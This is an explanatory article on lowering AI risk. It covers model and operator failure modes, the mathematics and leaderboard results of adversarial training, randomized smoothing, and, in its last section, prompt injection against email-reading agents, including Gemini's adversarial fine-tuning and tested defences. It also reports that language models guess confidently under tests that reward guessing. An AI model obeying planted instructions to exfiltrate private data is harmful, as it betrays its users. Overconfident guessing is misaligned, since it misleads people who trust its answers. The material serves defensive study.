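# Risk mitigation for AI systems: algorithmic measures, operator training and human-machine interface design

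## What can go wrong in an AI system and in its use?

Risk mitigation for an artificial intelligence (AI) system means lowering the chance that its mistakes hurt someone, or limiting the harm when they do. The core of such a system is a model, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in its training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. It may label an X-ray, score a loan application or answer a question in prose. Most serious uses also involve an operator, meaning anyone who uses or supervises the system or acts on its output, such as a radiologist, a loan officer or a person typing into a chatbot. When there is an operator, harm usually requires both a wrong output and a failure by the operator to notice or handle it. Remedies fall into three groups. Algorithmic measures change the model or the software around it. Training changes what operators know and practise. Human-machine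 interface design changes the means by which the system informs operators and they direct it, such as displays, alarms, prompts and controls.

### How models fail

Ordinary error is a wrong output on the kind of input the developers had in mind. For example, someone shows a chatbot a picture of coffee mugs, asks how many have no steam rising from them, and gets the wrong number. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, on 544 questions at about this level. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, compared with 90.8% for individual people on a subset of the questions. But the questions came in families of four close variants, and when a model had to answer each of the four variants correctly four times, the average for those five models dropped to 85.8%. If errors were random, a model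 that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen tries right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The errors evidently cluster on particular questions, so asking again is a weaker check than it seems. The exam is somewhat harsher than everyday use because it includes only questions that at least one model had already failed.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers trained a model on and the data it meets in use. Many people experienced its effects in 2020, when their phones stopped recognising them in a face mask. In July of that year NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a test of 89 commercial face-recognition algorithms, all developed before the pandemic, on photos to which its researchers had added digital masks. The most accurate algorithms failed to match a person to another photo about 0.3% of the time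 without a mask and about 5% of the time with one. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed 20% to 50% of the time with masks, although their software had not changed. False matches between different people held steady or became slightly rarer, so the shift made the algorithms more likely to lock owners out but did not make them more likely to let strangers in. Accuracy figures from before release would not have shown these effects.

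An adversarial example is an input, such as an image, that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Spam is a common and early example, and NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites work from 2004 on fooling spam filters. A simple filter scores each word in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer can add enough words typical of honest mail to bring the total back under the threshold, while a human reader still recognizes the message as an advertisement. Adversarial examples differ from distribution shift because an attacker searches for the model's errors. A model that errs on one input in a thousand looks safe if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker will look for that one input and can then send it repeatedly for as long as it works.

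Any of these errors does more damage when the system is overconfident. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They attribute the persistence of such answers partly to grading. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever p is above zero, so developers who tune their models to these tests train them to guess.

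The gap between a language model's confidence and its accuracy depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. On easy questions, the models were often underconfident. On the hardest version of one task, predicting a person's age at death to within a year, they averaged 34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6%.

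Those models date from 2025 and earlier, but more capable models still have the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which covered models from six laboratories, the models stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers in one part of the test.

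In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. Over the 87 problems that survived an audit, its forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The selection explains some of that gap, since choosing problems with high forecasts favours forecasts that are too high. The forecasts were still of some use for ranking the problems, as the model solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

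### How operators fail

Operators also misjudge how likely a model's answers are to be correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared language models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' answers and explanations. The people's confidence was a much poorer guide to accuracy, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

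Automation bias is the tendency to make two kinds of error when relying on a machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives definitions of both that are still useful. A commission error is following an automated instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

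Following satellite navigation in the wrong direction is an everyday example of a commission error. In the Swiss town of Herisau, drivers of cars and delivery vans looking for a residential street keep getting stranded on a steep gravel road that is closed to vehicles. They follow the device and ignore the signs, according to *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation. *Understanding Death by GPS* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collects 158 news reports of separate catastrophic incidents involving satellite navigation.

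Writers make omission errors when they miss a mistake because their word processor did not underline it. CBS News reported a study in which 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter, about half of them with the software's underlining and half without. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, students with high verbal test scores made an average of five errors without the software and 16 with it, while weaker students made 12.3 and 17. These averages are rough because the 33 students were split into four groups, and some of the errors were probably commission errors, since grammar software also suggests bad corrections. But the stronger students lost nearly all of their advantage when they used the software. Skitka found the omission effect in a more tightly controlled flight simulation, where students with a monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events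 and students without one missed 0.18.

Complacency means too little checking of a machine that usually works. For example, a cook with three pans on the stove stops looking at the rice cooker because it has switched itself off correctly every night for years. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in both experts and novices when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. On this account, complacency is partly reasonable, since attention to a machine that is nearly always right has to be taken from other tasks. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping products of the same limits on attention. Roughly, automation bias shows in the decision an operator makes after failing to check.

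Operators can also rely on a system too little. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. For example, a driver whose navigation system once led to a closed bridge may switch it off for good and then sit in traffic jams it would have avoided. Earlier research cited in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field study of customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that people abandon algorithms after minor mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) contrasts over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, with under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Under-reliance gets less attention, partly because current AI errors tend to look plausible, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of automation bias and aversion among military cadets and the general public,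 argues that aversion can do as much harm. A remedy that only makes operators more suspicious may replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about what an automated system is doing or will do next. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for tonight's last train, believing that it is searching the web, when web search is off and the answer comes from training data a year old. The model may be working as its developers intended, but the operator has lost track of which of its behaviours is active and so checks its output too much or too little.

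Loss of skill takes longer to appear. A person who has driven by satellite navigation for ten years may be unable to cross their own city without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. It is unclear how far this single study generalises. If the effect is common, it is a problem because most plans for handling a failed model assume that a competent person can take over.

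### Which remedy answers which risk

Algorithmic measures include adversarial training, ensembles and selective prediction. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs altered to make it fail, so that it learns to handle them. NIST counts this among the most promising defences against adversarial examples, though it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one, for example by majority vote. In selective prediction, also called deferral, the system withholds output that it rates as unreliable and leaves the decision to a person.

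Operator training includes failure-exposure training, in which operators encounter real or staged errors of the system they will use. Interface design includes cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for example through a form where they enter their own answer first. The table lists the main problem each measure is meant to address, but experiments are needed to determine whether the measure works.

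| Risk | Algorithmic measures | Operator training | Interface design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary error | Ensembles, deferral | Practice on the model's typical errors | Evidence shown beside the output |
| Distribution shift | Deferral on unfamiliar inputs | Knowledge of the conditions the model suits | Warning that an input is unfamiliar |
| Adversarial examples | Adversarial training | Little, if the change is invisible | Little, for the same reason |
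| Misplaced confidence | Better calibration | Experience of the model's real hit rate | Display of uncertainty |
| Automation bias | None directly | Failure-exposure training | Cognitive forcing |
| Complacency | None directly | Failure-exposure training | Prompts to check |
| Algorithm aversion | None directly | Feedback on the model's record and one's own | Reasons for the advice |
| Mode confusion | None directly | Drill in the system's modes | Display of the current mode and next action |
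| Loss of skill | None directly | Regular practice without the system | A request for the operator's own answer first |

Adversarial training and ensembles aim to prevent wrong outputs, while operator training and interface design mostly help people catch them. Deferral does some of each, since it holds back a doubtful output but then depends on the person who receives the case. Prevention does not require anyone's attention, which matters most for AI agents, systems that act on their own and give people fewer chances to step in. Operators, however, can catch errors that no developer foresaw, provided they recognise them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of current methods is reliable enough for critical uses, and they describe organisations layering several safeguards for that reason.

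When an operator checks a model's output, the number of errors that pass is the number of cases times the model's error rate times the share of errors the operator misses. If a model errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and the operator catches half of the errors, 50 pass. A better model that errs in only 50 cases would reduce that to 25 if the operator still caught half. But if the operator notices the improvement, trusts the model more and catches only 20% of its errors, 40 pass. These figures, and all those in the next table, are illustrative.

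| Per 1,000 cases | Model's errors | Operator catches | Errors that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Better model, equally careful operator | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Better model, more trusting operator | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| Slightly better model, more trusting operator | 80 | 20% | 64 |

In the last row, where the catch rate is 20%, the new model must err in fewer than 62.5 of 1,000 cases for the pair to do better than it did with the old model. If the model improves by less than that, the overall result gets worse. There is some evidence that catch rates do move this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size.

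The calculation also omits algorithm aversion. If an operator overrules 2% of the old model's 900 correct outputs and gets those cases wrong, this adds 18 errors to the 50 that go uncaught. Greater vigilance can increase both the share of errors caught and the number of errors added this way, so a trial that counts only the errors operators catch will overstate the benefit of a remedy that makes them distrust every output.

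The operator may not be the only reason a catch rate falls. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an issue brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the causes of automation bias into three levels: user, technical design and organisation. User factors are knowledge, experience, and trust in the system and in oneself. Technical design covers how the system can fail, how its interface is laid out and what feedback it gives. The organisation sets the procedures, training requirements and policies for using the system. Time pressure, workload and stress can make the bias better or worse at any level. Because the scheme is based on case studies, it does not measure how much each cause contributes.

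There are three possible reasons why the operator now catches 20% of errors. The operator may believe the new model is better than it is. The screen may show doubtful and sound outputs in the same way. Or management may have doubled the number of cases each operator handles per hour because of the new accuracy figure, in which case neither training nor a new display will restore the time needed for checking.

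## How does adversarial training work, and how much does it buy?

Adversarial training is the main algorithmic defence against adversarial examples. Researchers have tested it mostly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. These models receive an image as a list of numbers, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers.

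### Why small changes can mislead a model

The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and answers "cat" if the total, called the score, is above zero. Suppose an attacker may change every input by at most some small amount ε. The attacker's best move is to lower every input that has a positive weight by ε and raise every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes pushes the score down, so they add up:

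largest drop in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + ... + |wₙ|)

With 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the sum in brackets is 30.72. A common choice of ε is 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so no input moves by more than about 3% of its range. The score still drops by about 0.96. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, a score of 0.5 means a 62% chance of a cat, and the attack lowers it to −0.46, or 39%.

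Random noise of the same size hardly changes the score. If each input moves up or down by ε with equal probability, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, while the deliberate change moves it 55 times as far.

Neural networks behave roughly linearly very close to any one image, so the attacker can use the gradient in place of the weights. For each input, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) rises as that input rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in 2015, along with an attack based on it, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

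### Training on the worst change

If an attacker can compute a damaging change, so can the developer, who can then train on it. The developer first needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to change. The usual one for images gives the attacker full knowledge of the model and lets every input move by up to ε. Training becomes a problem with one optimisation nested inside another:

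minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, f the model, θ its weights and L the loss. δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the threat model permits. The inner maximization represents the attacker's choice of δ, and the outer minimization represents the developer's choice of θ. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only "no change".

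Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Developers approximate it with projected gradient steps, a method that Madry and colleagues established for this purpose in a paper published in 2018. For each batch of training images, the loop is:

1. Start from a random permitted change to each image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every input by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
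3. Bring back to the limit any input that has moved more than ε from its original value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times in all.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of 2/255 with ε at 8/255. An input that starts at +3/255 and keeps a positive gradient goes to +5/255, then +7/255, then +9/255, and the projection returns it to +8/255. Ten steps are enough to move an input from the wrong end of its range to the other. Each weight update changes which δ is worst, so the search has to start again for each batch. By their count, a training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

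### Cheap versions that collapse

Most of that extra computation comes from the ten steps, so several groups have tried to train with one, using the fast gradient sign method. This often causes catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to almost zero within a few passes over the data, and often within a single pass. Accuracy against the one-step attack rises at the same time, sometimes above accuracy on unaltered images, so testing only with the attack used in training will miss the failure.

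*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) links the collapse to the fixed size of the step. The altered images used in training all lie at one distance from the originals, so the model can learn to classify them correctly by bending its decision boundary around them while remaining vulnerable to smaller changes. One collapsed model, trained with changes of 8/255, held up well against one-step changes of 6/255 but poorly against changes of 2/255.

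The remedy estimates how sharply the loss curves near the training images, using gradients that training already computes, and shortens the step where the curve is sharp. It also draws a random step for each input, up to that length. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, accuracy under a strong test attack was 0.42% after one-step training and 35.54% with the new method. Two other fast methods that work on more common test sets scored below 2%. Removing the random draw barely changed accuracy against a ten-step attack (45.56% to 45.35%), but removing the adaptive step length reduced it to 17.23%, so nearly all of the benefit on this data evidently comes from choosing the step length well.

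### Results on a common test

The strong test attack was AutoAttack, the standard on the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The leaderboard was set up because researchers kept publishing defences that later attacks broke. Its best-known track uses CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each entry has a clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model gets right, and a robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under a stated attack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still got right after the previous ones. Three of them use gradients, and the fourth needs only the model's outputs. Because a better attack might fool the model on more images, robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true figure.

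In a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard stored in April 2026, an undefended network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The 2018 model by Madry and colleagues had 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The top entry, the largest model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. So the best adversarially trained model classifies about three in four images correctly under attack, but an attacker who can make changes of this size still succeeds on the rest.

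That model was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). In July, Bunzel noted in *VanillaBench* (2026) that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. But the leaderboard no longer includes the best published result. A 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They used a vision transformer, which relates all patches of an image to one another. Earlier record holders used convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The paper reports a gain of 3.9 points over an older record of 71.07%, but the gain over the leaderboard's top entry is only 1.3 points.

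The second-place entry shows how an upper bound can mislead. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to the top model, replacing small variations in the network's internal signals with their average value. Under AutoAttack it scored 75.28%, apparently a new record. But because MeanSparse returns the same value for slightly different inputs, its gradient there is zero, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. Evaluators can get round this by leaving the model unchanged but using a smooth approximation of MeanSparse when they compute the gradient. With this change, robust accuracy was 73.10%, slightly below that of the top model without MeanSparse. The uncorrected figure still circulates, and Bunzel uses it to name MeanSparse the most robust model.

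Adaptive evaluation tests a defence with attacks designed for it, rather than only with a fixed list of known attacks. One leaderboard entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators attacked it with images made to fool the model it was built on. Another entry's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under adaptive evaluation. Croce and colleagues exclude some types of defence from the leaderboard, including models with zero gradients and models that act at random, because no standard attack reliably measures their robustness.

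### Is more computing the answer?

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why such a small test remained unsolved. They trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million adjustable weights, on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the results with a formula of this form:

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and E the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial images are. The fit implied that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computing, beat that 267-million-weight model by about a percentage point. The 73.71% model was trained with more resources, using over 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million artificial images.

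The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching the estimated level of human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. This is an extrapolation over roughly nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks, so nobody knows when anyone will reach 90%. Work by Wu and colleagues suggests that network design can shift the curve. Training data also matters a great deal. A transformer they trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images kept 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step attack, compared with 73.8% when nine in ten training images were artificial.

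To find out why the ceiling is below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under attack. The people were on average 25% less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. If we assume they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy over the full test set is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4's figure is 85.31%.

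The team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network. With the invalid images removed, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Some of the missing 26 points are therefore due to a fault in the test, which still counts "horse" as the correct answer after the attack has made a horse look like a deer.

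The human figure is rough because all three people tested belonged to the research team and the altered images were designed to fool the network, not people. But their lower score on the altered images is hard to explain unless some of the changes altered what the picture shows. The gap between the best model and people is still about 17 points after correcting for these faulty images, so they account for the smaller part of it.

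### The cost on ordinary images

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy), but seldom what it would have been without adversarial training. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 robust models from the leaderboard. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, compared first with the best ordinary model on the same test and then with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger images. In the second row, the limit applies to the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) rather than to each input separately.

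| Test and permitted change | Models | Average robust accuracy | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against similar ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per input | 98 | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, overall length 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per input | 38 | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per input | 30 | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, although about half of its comparisons use a stand-in because nobody had published a figure for the exact design. If only exact matches are counted, the CIFAR-100 loss is 14.0 points. The figures are also averages over models going back to 2018. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are 5.9 points behind the best ordinary one.

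Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks occur. For a photo-sorting program that nobody has reason to attack, adversarial training mostly adds mistakes. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is right 99.5% of the time on unaltered images. If it gets nothing right under attack, like the undefended network on the leaderboard, then the top robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. Against the undefended network itself, which is right on 94.78% of unaltered images, the threshold is about 1.5%. This calculation counts all errors equally, but an attacker will choose the ones that do the most damage, so a system that guards something valuable may need protection at much lower attack rates.

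Some theorists hold that part of the loss in clean accuracy is unavoidable. Some of the patterns that help a model tell cats from dogs are so faint that a permitted change can reverse them, so a robust model can't rely on them. This argument has some merit, but current models can still improve on both clean and robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues made their transformer larger and trained it for longer, clean accuracy rose from 94.35% to 95.76% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one in an ensemble can also reduce the trade-off, and one such entry on the leaderboard has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy.

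Adversarial training also affects calibration. Croce and colleagues found that robust models are markedly underconfident. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that robust networks typically assign 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. An operator who reads a robust network's confidence scores literally will distrust a lot of correct output.

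### Why adversarial examples persist

After more than a decade of work, researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Proposed explanations include local linearity and reliance on faint patterns. Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. For each class, they consider all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, including images no camera would take. If the set of "cat" images fills nearly the whole space of possible images, any picture of a dog has a "cat" image close by.

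To measure such a set, they start from random noise, adjust it until the network is confident that it sees a cat, and repeat this many times. They then count the directions in which the resulting images vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

Each λ is the variance of the images along one direction. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas for real photographs of one class it is about 10. Most of the images that the network classifies as cats with high confidence look like static to a person.

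Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower dimension, although none had been trained for low dimension. The most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, images made from noise began to look like a horse, dog or deer.

The correlation supports the geometric account but does not prove that dimension is the cause, because adversarial training might lower the dimension as a side effect of whatever makes it work. The causal part of the argument rests on a simplified model in which each set is an ellipsoid. In that model, the average squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension grows. But a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 inputs has a squared length of only about 3, so an attacker could not reach even the nearer ellipsoid. The distances measured in real networks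 are better evidence, because they do fall towards zero. The claim that robustness requires dimensions close to those of human concepts remains a hypothesis, but it could be tested by training a network for low dimension directly and seeing whether it resists attack.

If robust networks learned to see as people do, they would probably also agree with people about unfamiliar images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the models confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

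Each of the four models agreed with the human choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), as guessing would. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design forces the models' average to be about 50%, because when two models disagree, a person who picks one of their two labels agrees with exactly one of them. People could still have sided regularly with one particular model, but they did not. In a simulation where the human choices followed one of the models, that model's agreement reached 85.5% to 87.9%.

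Comparing people with 17 other robust models is fairer, because those models played no part in making the pictures. The models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy were not detectably closer to people. Reznik and colleagues attribute this to the adversarial training objective. Its inner maximum covers only images within ε of a training image, and the formula does not specify where the boundary between lion and race car should lie further from the training images.

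### Protection against one kind of change

The same limitation matters for security, because a real attacker need not stay within the threat model. One limit on the leaderboard allows a change of up to 8/255 in each input, and another allows a change with an overall length of up to 0.5. The second lets an attacker change a single input by half its range, 16 times as far as the first allows. Conversely, changing every input by 8/255 gives an overall length of 1.74, more than three times the second limit. Training against one limit therefore covers only some of the changes the other allows. Rotating an image or altering its colours may fall outside both, and an attacker who rewords a prompt to a language model faces no such numerical limit.

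*Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten leaderboard models and reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points. A norm is a way of measuring the size of a change. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's reference table lists one model's robust accuracy as 64.58%, while the leaderboard lists it as 60.73%. But one would expect a large gap from the arithmetic.

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue against equating robustness with accuracy under a particular attack, because developers cannot foresee all future attacks or conditions of use. Attack-based testing is also slow. AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one processor to test a single large model on 1,000 images. They propose checking whether the inputs a model is most sensitive to follow the visible structure of the picture, which takes seconds. Their score ranked pairs of models in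 the same order as attack-based tests about 84% of the time. That may be good enough to decide which models to test first, but the score does not show how many attacks a given model will withstand.

### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

All the robust accuracies above rest on attacks that failed, and a better attack may succeed later. Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee instead. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the system makes many copies of the image and adds fresh random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model classifies every copy, and the system returns the most common answer. If the model gives that answer with probability p, greater than one half, then no change with an overall length below R can alter the result:

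R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. In the worst case, the images that receive the winning answer lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the shift is straight towards that boundary. The probability of the winning answer then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − length of δ / σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R.

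With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. No attack of that length or shorter can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. In practice, the system estimates p from a finite number of copies and uses a cautious lower limit, so the guarantee has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

However, the model has to recognise pictures through the noise, which lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1, which allows much larger radii. Certification also took 100,000 noisy copies per image. The guarantee covers changes up to a certain overall length, whereas the leaderboard's usual threat model limits the change to each input. A change of 8/255 in every input of a CIFAR-10 image has an overall length of 1.74, and to cover it, a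 system with σ = 0.5 would need the same answer on about 99.97% of the copies.

Other methods directly prove robustness against per-input changes. RobustBench lists one such model, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points below its true robust accuracy. But its clean accuracy is 44.73%, so it misclassifies more than half of unaltered images.

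## Does adversarial training protect language models and agents?

Text has no useful counterpart to ε, the numerical limit on changes to an image. Deleting the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence. An attacker can also reword a whole paragraph without changing the request it contains. Often there is no original text to stay close to, because the sender of a hostile email can write anything. The inner maximisation therefore has no clearly bounded set to search.

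The harmful text may also be legible. An AI agent that handles email receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails as one long sequence of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in that sequence, such as a line in an email telling the agent to forward the user's messages to a stranger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to models imperfectly separating instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not. Filters for offensive content help little because forwarding an email is an ordinary request and only its source is wrong.

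### Training on attacks that worked

In 2022, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen fine-tuned three small versions of the language model GPT-3, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. They describe this work in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025). They put tags around the user's text and taught the models to work on the tagged text without obeying any instructions in it. In one example, the task is to correct the grammar of a passage that contains an order to print a hateful sentence. The right answer is the corrected passage, with the order still in it as text.

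Before fine-tuning, 18% to 31% of attempts to hijack the task succeeded, depending on the model, and afterwards none did. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that later research exposed limits in such defences. They also concluded that larger models are easier to hijack, though their figures barely support this (26% for the smallest GPT-3 model and 24% for the largest). The idea is still reasonable, since a model must be good at following instructions to follow a planted one. Shi and colleagues found that better instruction-following did make some models easier to attack.

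Nobody can list every possible attack, so developers now use automated search in place of the inner maximisation and repeat it as the model changes. Google DeepMind's cycle for its Gemini models runs roughly as follows:

1. Generate many realistic conversations in which the model uses tools, such as email or a calendar, and has access to private information.
2. Run automated attack programs against the current model and keep the planted texts that make it disobey the user.
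3. For each successful attack, produce the response the model should have given, which carries out the user's request and ignores the planted instruction.
4. Fine-tune the model on these conversations and responses.
5. Attack the new model afresh, and use what succeeds in the next round.

The good responses in step 3 come from the model itself. The team added a warning about private information to the prompt, then used a separate check to discard any response that still followed the planted instruction. Using the model's own responses keeps the training examples close to how it already writes, which lowers the risk of making it worse at other tasks. The examples also have to complete the user's task, because legitimate emails often contain instructions ("please reply by Friday") and a model that learned to stop at every instruction would be useless as an assistant.

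### The Gemini results

In the published tests, a user tells Gemini something private, such as a passport number, and later in the conversation asks it to summarise an email or a calendar event. The attacker controls the email or event but knows neither the private information nor the conversation, so the same planted text has to work across many conversations. An attack succeeds only if the model calls a function that passes the private information to the attacker. In every setting, at least one of three attack programs succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

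Shi and colleagues then compared eight defences in the calendar setting. Four changed what the model read:

- a description of injection attacks, with examples, placed before the retrieved text
- markers running through the retrieved text, with an instruction not to trust anything between them
- a rewording of the retrieved text by another model
- a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the retrieved text

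The other four tried to detect attacks. One was a statistical filter for improbable wording, and another had the model review its own response. The remaining two used a separate model to compare the response with either the retrieved text or the user's request alone.

In a fixed evaluation, which replayed attacks developed against the undefended model, only the warning helped much. The other three prompt changes helped slightly, and the detectors had middling results. Even with the statistical filter set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

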